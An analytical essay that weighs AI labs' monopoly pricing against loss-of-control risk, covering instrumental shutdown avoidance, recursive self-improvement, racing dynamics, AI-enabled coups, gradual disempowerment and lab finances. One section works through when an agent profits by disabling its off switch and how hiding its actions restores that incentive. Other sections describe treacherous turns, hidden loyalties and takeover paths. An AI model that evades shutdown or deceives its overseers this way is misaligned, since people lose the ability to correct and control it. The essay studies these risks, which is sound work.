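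Even accurate scoring doesn't always give a system the intended aim. The agent that learned to go to the coin's usual spot had earned its rewards by doing what the researchers wanted. Grey and Segerie also describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears aligned during training but acts on different priorities once it is deployed and capable enough to do so. A system that behaves well under supervision may therefore have the intended aim, or it may have another aim that good behaviour serves for now.

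Hinton takes seriously the possibility that a system clever enough to be dangerous would also understand what people meant. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes an interview in which he imagined telling an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, but a "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

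But an AI can understand an instruction without following its spirit, just as a student can know that an exam is meant to test understanding and still memorise the answers. Hinton thinks that greater intelligence might make people safer if an AI's main concern were human well-being, but that for now "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". The boat and coin experiments support the modest premise that training is unreliable, but they don't show how often the strongest models acquire seriously wrong aims, or whether developers would notice in time.

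### Why many goals give a reason to avoid shutdown

Hinton argues that a system pursuing a goal will work out subgoals, and that a system much smarter than people will often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done". Researchers call such subgoals instrumental because they are means to another goal. LeCun objects that intelligence doesn't in itself bring a desire to dominate, but Hinton's argument doesn't depend on such a desire.

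If an agent can either be switched off or keep running and bring about one of three results, it faces four possible outcomes. If its goal is a ranking of these outcomes, and every ranking is equally likely, being switched off comes first in only a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, the agent has a reason to keep running. If it could bring about 99 results, that share would rise to 99 per cent. Money and computing power widen the range of results within reach, so agents with many different goals also have a reason to acquire them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves a more general version of this for a broad class of decision problems.

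The proof concerns agents that choose perfectly, and it counts goals as if many of them were equally likely. Developers don't pick goals at random, and they can train a system to accept shutdown. An agent can also have a reason to avoid shutdown but a stronger reason not to try. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing a task, and there is a 10 per cent chance its operators will switch it off first. The agent loses 2 points if it disables the switch.

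| What the agent does | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 90 |
| Disables it when operators never notice | 98 |
| Disables it when operators notice half the time and deduct 50 points | 73 |
| Disables it when operators notice one time in ten and deduct 50 points | 93 |

Supervision removes an agent's incentive to misbehave as long as operators catch it often enough. If the agent gets better at hiding what it does, the incentive returns, even if its goal and the penalty stay the same.

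LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive for power. A model that answers one question and stops has little use for more computers. The argument that AI will seek power is stronger for agents that pursue a goal over many steps, which the labs are building. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's agents can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Whether such agents will resist shutdown depends on how developers train and supervise them, so a theorem about possible goals can't settle the question.

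### AI that speeds up its own development

Developers might solve these problems if they had enough time, but in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to doubt that they would have it. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

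The process is now called recursive self-improvement, though labs use the term differently (Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026)). Some mean any contribution AI makes to improving AI models, and others mean AI doing the whole job alone. Anthropic reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. It says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. But Clark, now at Anthropic, thinks it could happen soon, and that each version of Claude might then build the next "without human involvement" (Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026)).

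Amodei uses the term more loosely, for a process already under way. He writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He fears that this process, if left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that even a year or two more for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

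Safeguards could fall behind if AI development speeds up and testing doesn't. Suppose outside testers need six months to study a new model, and a lab replaces its models once a year. If development runs twice as fast, the replacement arrives as the testers finish. If it runs four times as fast, the replacement arrives three months before they finish. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, expects the pace to keep rising as AI does more of the research, because AI works much faster than people. A misaligned model that helped train its successor might also pass on its flaws.

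The best outside evidence on the pace of AI development comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier rate. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. Its estimates of the new rate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other labs' models.

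Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these figures. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping competitors.

Faster progress need not lead to the explosion that Good foresaw. Suppose that AI makes 80 per cent of research work ten times as fast and leaves the rest, such as waiting for large experiments to finish, unchanged. Research then takes 28 per cent of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only five times as fast. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that developers have used AI models to help build new ones for years. He said that attempts to have models improve AI systems themselves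 had produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that in the scenario Anthropic considers most likely, AI keeps speeding up software engineering but people stay in charge of model research.

METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop development from accelerating further over the next year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that such a sudden outcome would probably kill everyone. METR's figures don't support the second claim, because they measure the speed of research, not what the resulting systems would do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July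 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Even without an intelligence explosion, doubling the pace of AI progress is enough for safeguards to fall behind if safety work doesn't speed up as much. AI can help with safety research too, but much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A test can show clearly whether code runs faster, but not whether a model would behave well if nobody could stop it. This is some reason to expect AI to speed up capabilities work more than safety work, though nobody has measured the difference.

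### How a failure could become global and permanent

Many customers use the same few AI models, so a single flaw can appear in thousands of companies at once. Software also crosses borders in seconds. A failure could therefore be global, though not necessarily permanent. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10 per cent of the world's population and recovery remains possible. They call it existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, either because everyone had died or AI systems had permanently taken power from people.

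The botnet Amodei warns of would not meet the existential standard. It could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, but governments could isolate networks, replace infected machines and rebuild. Hinton, too, has warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). The 1986 nuclear disaster left a region uninhabitable, but it also led other countries to make their reactors safer. An AI accident of that kind could make a permanent loss of control less likely, if people learned from it.

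For the loss of control to be permanent, the AI systems would have to defeat every later attempt to correct them. They would also need electricity, spare parts and new chips. People supply all of these today, so a system that harmed the people who maintained it would soon stop running.

Those who fear permanent loss of control reply that this dependence on people will shrink as factories and power stations become more automated, and that an AI system could meanwhile pay or deceive people to do what it needed. They add that a capable system would have reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. This reply is coherent, but it makes the premise hard to test, because good behaviour would then be only weak evidence of safety. Critics may reasonably ask what evidence would count. The steps from a large accident to a permanent defeat remain the most speculative part of the argument.

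### Whether people can undo a monopoly

Several remedies exist for a lab that charges monopoly prices. A legislature can require it to let customers move their data and agents to a competitor, and a court can break it up. High prices attract new sellers, who can undercut it. A government can also tax the excess profit, if it can tell rent from a normal return. The tax would not lower prices, but it would return some of the money to the public. None of these remedies requires the lab's consent, and if one fails, people can try another.

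Ending a monopoly doesn't reverse all of its effects. If prices fall after ten years, a founder whose company failed in the third year doesn't get the company back. Monopolists can also use their rents to fight reform, as Tollison observed. A lab whose AI gave it a decisive advantage over governments might be able to ignore a court order.

Some people who fear loss of control share this worry. In November 2026 Aguirre and Max Tegmark, another founder of the Future of Life Institute, signed a statement condemning Anthropic for pursuing recursive self-improvement. The signatories also wanted to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "bid for technological dominance", according to Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove as an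 existential catastrophe. The claim that monopoly is reversible is therefore convincing for overcharging but much less convincing for extreme concentrations of power.

New competition can also make loss of control more likely. An open-weight model limits what the labs can charge, but its developer can't recall it once people have downloaded it. Malo Bourgon leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. In testimony to Canada's Parliament, published by openparliament.ca, he said that releasing very powerful models openly in perpetuity could create an unstable world "that we won't be able to control". He favoured open release for models that don't carry such risks. Governments can still act against monopoly prices through taxes and rules on moving data, which don't require publishing the most dangerous models.

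### Whether survival comes first

Tegmark asked prospective investors in Anthropic whether the return was "worth risking the lives of their loved ones". Such appeals rest on the idea that survival has priority because every other good, including fair prices, satisfying work and political freedom, depends on it. On this view, a threat to human survival matters more than any threat to people's income.

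Extinction would be worse than overcharging if both were certain, but the actual choice is between a likely overcharge and an uncertain catastrophe. If survival had absolute priority, society would have to accept any monopoly, however harsh, to reduce the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Almost nobody lives by such a rule, since people drive to work for ordinary wages even though driving carries a small risk of death.

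A defender can answer that a driver's death leaves everyone else alive, while extinction kills everyone and prevents all future generations. That is a strong reason to give extinction far more weight than the same risk to one person, but that weight still has to be multiplied by a probability. Putting survival first also doesn't show whether AI is a greater threat than an engineered pandemic or nuclear war, which threaten survival too, and the 2023 statement placed AI "alongside" them. The argument also doesn't cover the many loss-of-control scenarios in which humanity survives.

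People who find each step of the argument plausible can still reach very different probabilities. By the route described here, a permanent loss of control requires that systems become able to resist correction, that they pursue seriously wrong aims, and that people never recover. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 51 per cent, while someone who gives each step 20 per cent arrives at 0.8 per cent. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent within a decade lies between the two, but it is one researcher's judgement, and surveys of experts show wide disagreement.

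In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and writes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. If he is right, an estimate of the risk means little unless the forecaster states which choices it assumes. Someone may call loss of control unlikely because they expect the labs to be careful, and that estimate would give the labs no reason to be less careful.

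## Views that reject the choice between the two

Some people see little sense in ranking overcharging against loss of control, because the pursuit of profit drives both. If a lab delays a model for six months of safety testing and a competitor doesn't, the lab may lose customers who would have paid it for years, so how careful it is depends partly on its rivals. Others think both threats are less serious than the danger that a few people will use obedient AI to dominate everyone else. Still others think that people with either fear underestimate how much laws, professions and workplaces will shape the outcome.

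### How competition can cause a loss of control

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman analysed a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

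A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the hostility between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given the other teams' choices.

Suppose two fully hostile teams (e = 1) with µ = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning gives it a working AI 80 per cent of the time, so it gains 0.008. It already had an even chance of winning, and a disaster is now 0.01 more likely when it wins, so it loses 0.005. The cut leaves the team better off, and the other team has the same reason to cut. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where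 the gain and the loss are both 0.005.

The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. Both teams would have done better by agreeing on complete safety, since each would have had an even chance of building an AI certain to work. Neither team can achieve this alone, because a team that stays careful while its rival cuts corners will probably lose.

With n teams, the level of safety in this case is

s = µ / (e × n)

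or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams it falls to 0.2. A team's own carelessness harms it only when it wins, and each of the five wins just one time in five.

If all skill levels are public, the most skilled team can be only as careful as its lead allows. Suppose it leads the runner-up by 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.2, and would prefer a nearly 20 per cent chance of success to losing and getting nothing. The leader therefore cuts its own level to 0.3, so that the runner-up could win only by taking no precautions at all. The average lead between two teams is a third, so the chance of disaster averages 67 per cent.

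The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but open information is safer than private information when teams are less hostile. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

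This model has no prices, but profit can enter through e. A lab that expects the winner to lock in customers for years has more to lose from coming second, so it will accept more danger to come first. The hope of future rents can therefore make a loss of control more likely, even if nobody collects them. Rules that make it easier for customers to change suppliers would then reduce both threats, because winning would be worth less. Grey and Segerie go further and treat racing as an amplifier of every kind of AI risk, including misuse.

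Armstrong and colleagues chose simple assumptions to expose the incentives, so the percentages are not forecasts. Two of those assumptions fit the AI market imperfectly. The first is that a single winner takes everything, but labs release new models several times a year and can win customers back. The second is that precautions always slow a team down, but competition rewards some kinds of safety, since an agent that deleted its customers' files would sell badly. Customers can see that kind of damage, but they can't easily see whether an agent would resist being shut down, so competition gives labs much less reason to prevent such resistance.

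### What happens if one lab pulls ahead

In this model, a team has no reason to skimp on safety if it has no rivals or if everyone knows it is far ahead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. A merger would also remove the rivals that limit what the winner can do with its AI.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) explains how this could happen without a merger. The leading labs are within a few months of each other. But if AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old speed. The leader's AI might then be so much stronger that no other system could defend against it. Police forces and armies would depend on one company, and we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

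Cotra points out that one obvious remedy, keeping several companies level, makes the race closer and leaves each company less time for alignment work. She is more interested in requiring labs to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would need to verify both.

The rule on sales would stop a lab from keeping its strongest AI to itself. It would also stop a lab from holding back a model because of its hacking ability, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The rule on obedience avoids that problem, but inspectors would need a reliable way to detect hidden loyalties in a trained model. If antitrust law allowed it, labs could also agree to slow down together, which would ease the race without creating a single winner.

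### Power through obedient AI

Some lab leaders are uneasy about their own position. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports an interview in which Amodei said that power was concentrating in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident". In its most extreme form, the worry is that this concentration of power could lead to a coup.

Seizing a country has always required the help of soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse, leak the plan or change sides. Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI that can do their jobs would remove that check. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. A lab's leaders could secretly train a model to serve them, and the hidden loyalty would spread as armies and ministries adopted the model. A small group could also keep the best systems for itself and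 use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Davidson and colleagues consider the danger of such coups comparable in importance to a takeover by AI, and more neglected.

A company could give its AI away and still use it to seize power, and wide adoption would make a hidden loyalty in the system more useful. The AI would not have to be misaligned, since it would be doing exactly what its controllers want. Alignment research that makes systems follow orders reliably could even make such a coup easier, unless the systems also learn to refuse illegal orders.

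*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by a writer who posts as nonplus (2026), gives the most detailed estimate. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was only an even chance that both assumptions hold would get about 12 per cent. The inputs are gut estimates, as nonplus acknowledges.

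Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader who joins forces with a leading lab. Scenarios led by the head of a company add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. On these estimates, someone who fears concentrated power has reason to watch governments at least as closely as the labs.

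Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suppose. He is writing about rogue AI, but a company's chief executive would face many of the same obstacles, including an army that someone else commands. The objection applies less to a president who already commands the army and wants AI to replace the officers who might disobey.

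A coup could also turn into a loss of control. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI to take power for them and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. A misaligned system would then have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy and, less visibly, because these systems have always needed people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Companies have to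 please people because people have money to spend, mainly from doing work that companies need.

To see how this protection could fade, suppose a government collects $80 of every $100 in revenue from workers. A policy that cut workers' output, and the tax on it, by a tenth would cost the government $8. If AI companies came to supply $90 of every $100 and workers only $10, the same policy would cost it $1. Workers would still have their votes, but the government would have lost most of its financial reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to today's oil states, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

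Competition would push institutions to let AI make decisions. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a state that kept people in charge of its defence might fall behind its rivals. Remedies in one area can move the problem to another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would keep their spending power but depend on the government for it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two forms of disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay prosperous but no longer steer events. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the absolute form could plausibly end in extinction, and that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

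This process does not require a monopoly. It would probably go faster in a fiercely competitive market with cheap AI, because firms would replace people sooner. Unlike a sudden loss of control, it could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked and none plotted against anyone. Unlike in a coup, the executives and politicians who delegate decisions gradually lose influence along with everyone else.

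| | Who gains power | Do the AI systems follow instructions? | Are high prices necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent extraction | The labs' owners, within existing institutions | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden loss of control | AI systems | No | No |
| AI-enabled coup | A few people | Yes | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI-run companies and states that no longer need people | Mostly, task by task | No |

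Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, every feedback loop makes matters worse. Real societies argue, organise and fight over new technology, and they often act on what they expect to happen, as depositors do when a rumour starts a run on a sound bank. Jedlička adapts the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He expects AI to provoke major social conflict, which could redirect or reverse the loss of human control.

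Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They doubt that people would coordinate in time, because companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of that profit influencing politics and public opinion, and countries that held back would grow more slowly than others. Jedlička's criticism is convincing against any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but people could still lose the conflict. Strikes and tax revolts work because employers and governments need the people who take part. If AI reduces that need, resistance is more likely to succeed while people's work still matters.

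### Institutions and slow adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They disagree with executives who predict a century of progress within a few years. They argue that the industry's strongest critics make the same mistake, and concentrate on slowing AI down because they too assume that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

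In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients would not immediately get ten times as many treatments. Many sceptics end their argument there, but Kapoor and colleagues also want to ask how testing and regulation could become faster without becoming less safe. They criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and cite opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

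Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made the argument about slow adoption a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of their examples is a tool that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had spotted the infection first. After such failures, hospitals and regulators have good reason to test new tools slowly, and slow adoption also keeps switching costs down.

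Kapoor and colleagues agree on several points with people who fear loss of control. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and are building tests to give early warning of it. But they dispute the evidence that this automation is about to happen. Most existing tests use tasks whose results are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

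Those results date from July 2026, so stronger models may already do better. The group plans to repeat the tests regularly. The results do not contradict METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, because that estimate covered well-defined tasks.

A more serious difficulty is that slow adoption does little to contain dangers that begin inside a lab. Lambert (2026) observes in *Where I stand on RSI* that the frontier labs are the organisations now running thousands of AI agents at once. These labs don't need a hospital's approval to use AI in their own research. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't depend on slow-moving customers either. Institutions outside the labs can delay mass unemployment or dependence on one supplier, but they have much less effect on how quickly a lab builds the next model.

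Lambert is closer to Kapoor and colleagues than to the people who fear extinction. He thinks the labs' anxious, competitive culture amplifies every concern about AI, and recalls that the main dangers people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. Those missed dates are a reason to distrust precise forecasts, but they are little evidence about whether a lab that automated its own research could keep control of the resulting systems.

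Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient to dangers that get out of a lab, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. A hospital with enough trained staff and paper procedures to work for a week without its AI supplier can cope with a cyberattack by a swarm of agents. It can also refuse a sudden price increase without endangering its patients. Steckler makes a similar case for military AI. He thinks many of the measures against today's poorly controlled systems would also reduce the more extreme risks. Preparations like these are useful whichever threat is larger, but they cost money every year. A hospital that cuts its spare staff will look more efficient than others until something goes wrong, so unless the law requires spare staff or public funding pays for them, many hospitals will probably cut them.

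## Whether the labs can charge far above cost for long

Rent extraction is a lasting threat only if the labs can hold prices well above cost for years. The evidence looks contradictory, partly because people use "the price of AI" to mean different things. Labs publish a list price for each model, usually per million tokens (word fragments). Researchers track the lowest price for a fixed level of ability, whichever model supplies it, and finance departments track the total bill.

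The list price of the best model, the price of a given level of ability, and a customer's total bill can move in different directions. Suppose a company paid $10 a task last year for the best model to do 10,000 tasks. A small model now does the same tasks equally well for 77 cents each, but the newest model costs $14 a task, and staff give it 40,000 harder ones. The list price of the best model has risen 40 per cent, the price of last year's ability has fallen 13-fold, and the bill has risen from $100,000 to $560,000. These figures don't include the lab's costs, so they don't show whether it earns a rent.

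### Prices in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both raised list prices in April 2026. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculates that GPT-5.5 cost twice as much through the API as GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6, allowing for a change in how it divides text into tokens. Prices had fallen in 2025. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 but $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor.

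List prices have changed little across the market. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compiled 21,024 posted prices and found that the average price of models on sale rose about 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Over the same period, sellers cut the prices of existing models by about 7 per cent a year.

Many business customers also lost a discount. Anthropic's Enterprise plan used to include a typical workday's use in the price of a seat. It now costs $20 a month per seat plus API prices for whatever the employee uses. Anthropic dates the change to November 2025, but existing customers find out when they renew. Willison pays $100 a month for an individual Anthropic plan, and in 30 days he used Claude Code tokens that would have cost $1,199.79 at API prices. The same use would cost a company about $1,220 on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI moved its coding tool to usage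 billing in April 2026.

This resembles the profit-taking that critics expect to follow low opening prices, but a supplier that stops selling below cost isn't yet collecting a rent, and the new bills don't show whether the old prices were below cost. Uber used up its full-year AI budget for 2026 within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. Willison thinks this reflects demand more than price, because Uber set the budget before the tool became good enough for heavy use.

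The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen sharply. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

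Roodman and Bye's thirteen-fold fall in price is a drop of 92 per cent a year, whereas Zhu estimates only about 40 per cent, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 per cent. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu includes posted prices at every level of ability. A customer therefore gets the faster fall only by switching to the cheapest model each time one appears, which a locked-in customer can't do. Zhu also found no fall between January and July 2026, though that estimate is imprecise. Zhu could not establish that completing a task at constant quality had become cheaper, but the task data covered only 14 of the 87 models at Epoch's low-cost frontier.

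Total spending has still risen steeply. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, put the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Cheaper tokens probably explain little of this increase. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one. If it is 1.1, a 10 per cent price cut raises use by about 12 per cent and spending by about 1 per cent. Most of the increase must come from new customers, better models and new uses such as coding agents. A bigger bill is therefore weak evidence of overcharging, because the customer may be getting more.

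### What the labs earn

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results, which Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
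| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to computing power bought under short-term deals, which costs far more than capacity under multi-year contracts. The loss also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges the company would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue. The adjusted margin of 15 per cent also excludes pay in shares, which is a real cost to the other shareholders.

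The much larger net losses in the filing are a poor measure of how the business is performing. The third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because Anthropic's convertible notes, a form of debt that turns into shares, had gained value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains an earlier $80 billion loss the same way and notes that cash flow in the first half of the year was a positive $3.9 billion.

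The margin on serving customers is higher than the margin on the whole business. PitchBook (2026), an investment-research firm, estimated before the filing that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44 per cent in the second quarter. On revenue of $11.6 billion, that would leave about $5.1 billion after the cost of running the models. Operating profit was less than $1 billion, so about $4.1 billion would have gone on research, training, sales and other expenses.

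Some of what customers pay AI labs may go to the labs' suppliers as rent. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, almost 60 per cent of its revenue. If chips and data centres are scarce, their owners can charge a premium, and customers may overpay for AI even if the lab earns only a normal return.

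Less is known about OpenAI's finances. Its revenue run rate had passed $40 billion by August. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites a Financial Times report on a private presentation that projected a free-cash-flow deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Free cash flow is what remains after operating costs, taxes and investment. A company with a deficit that large isn't living off rents yet, though it may be spending heavily in the hope of earning them later.

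A lab can make a good margin on every request and still lose money on the model. Suppose it spends $3 billion on training and, after paying to serve customers, earns $2 billion from the model in the first quarter. If those earnings fall by two thirds every quarter, they total $3 billion over the model's life, and investors get their money back with no return. If they fall by only a third every quarter, they total $6 billion, and some of the extra $3 billion is probably rent.

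Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score fell by about 66 per cent a quarter soon after a model first reached it, and by about 32 per cent a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. Profits need not fall with prices, since serving costs fall too, but how long the premium lasts matters at least as much as its initial size.

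Training is also largely a recurring cost, because a lab that stopped would soon have an outdated model and struggle to keep its customers. Goldstein and Salib think that earlier models have paid off and that the labs' losses probably reflect heavy investment in growth and new research. If so, a lab could one day spend less on research and keep the difference, but only if its rivals spent less too.

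### What a high stock-market value implies

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October, Mowshowitz reports, and a month later the market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. The gap means investors expect profits far above a normal return on the money invested so far, but it doesn't prove that those profits exist.

If a company's founders invest $100 billion and it will earn $30 billion a year forever, its shares will be worth $300 billion to investors who require a 10 per cent return. The rent is $20 billion a year, the profit above a 10 per cent return on the founders' investment. Someone who buys shares at the market price still earns only 10 per cent, because the price includes the value of the future rents, which the founders received when they sold. If competition then halves the profit, the new shareholders lose half their money because they paid for rents that never came.

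Peterson uses the spring 2026 valuations of OpenAI ($852 billion) and Anthropic ($965 billion) to calculate the revenue needed in ten years to justify them.

| Return investors require | Share of revenue eventually left as free cash | Combined revenue needed in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $2.79 trillion |
| 10% | 40% | $733 billion |

In the first case, about three quarters of the value comes from cash that the companies would earn after year ten. The valuations therefore depend on wide margins that last, which is what people who fear rent extraction predict. But they don't depend only on selling access to models. Peterson says investors may also have in mind other sources of income, such as advertising, stakes in service companies and possible royalties on drugs. A lab could get rich from royalties on a medicine that AI helped to discover without overcharging software companies.

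### How readily customers switch

The writer Cory Doctorow has observed that switching chatbots costs almost nothing. Someone who uses ChatGPT can ask Claude the same question and will notice a difference mainly in the style of the answer. If businesses could switch as easily, no lab could charge much more than its rivals for long.

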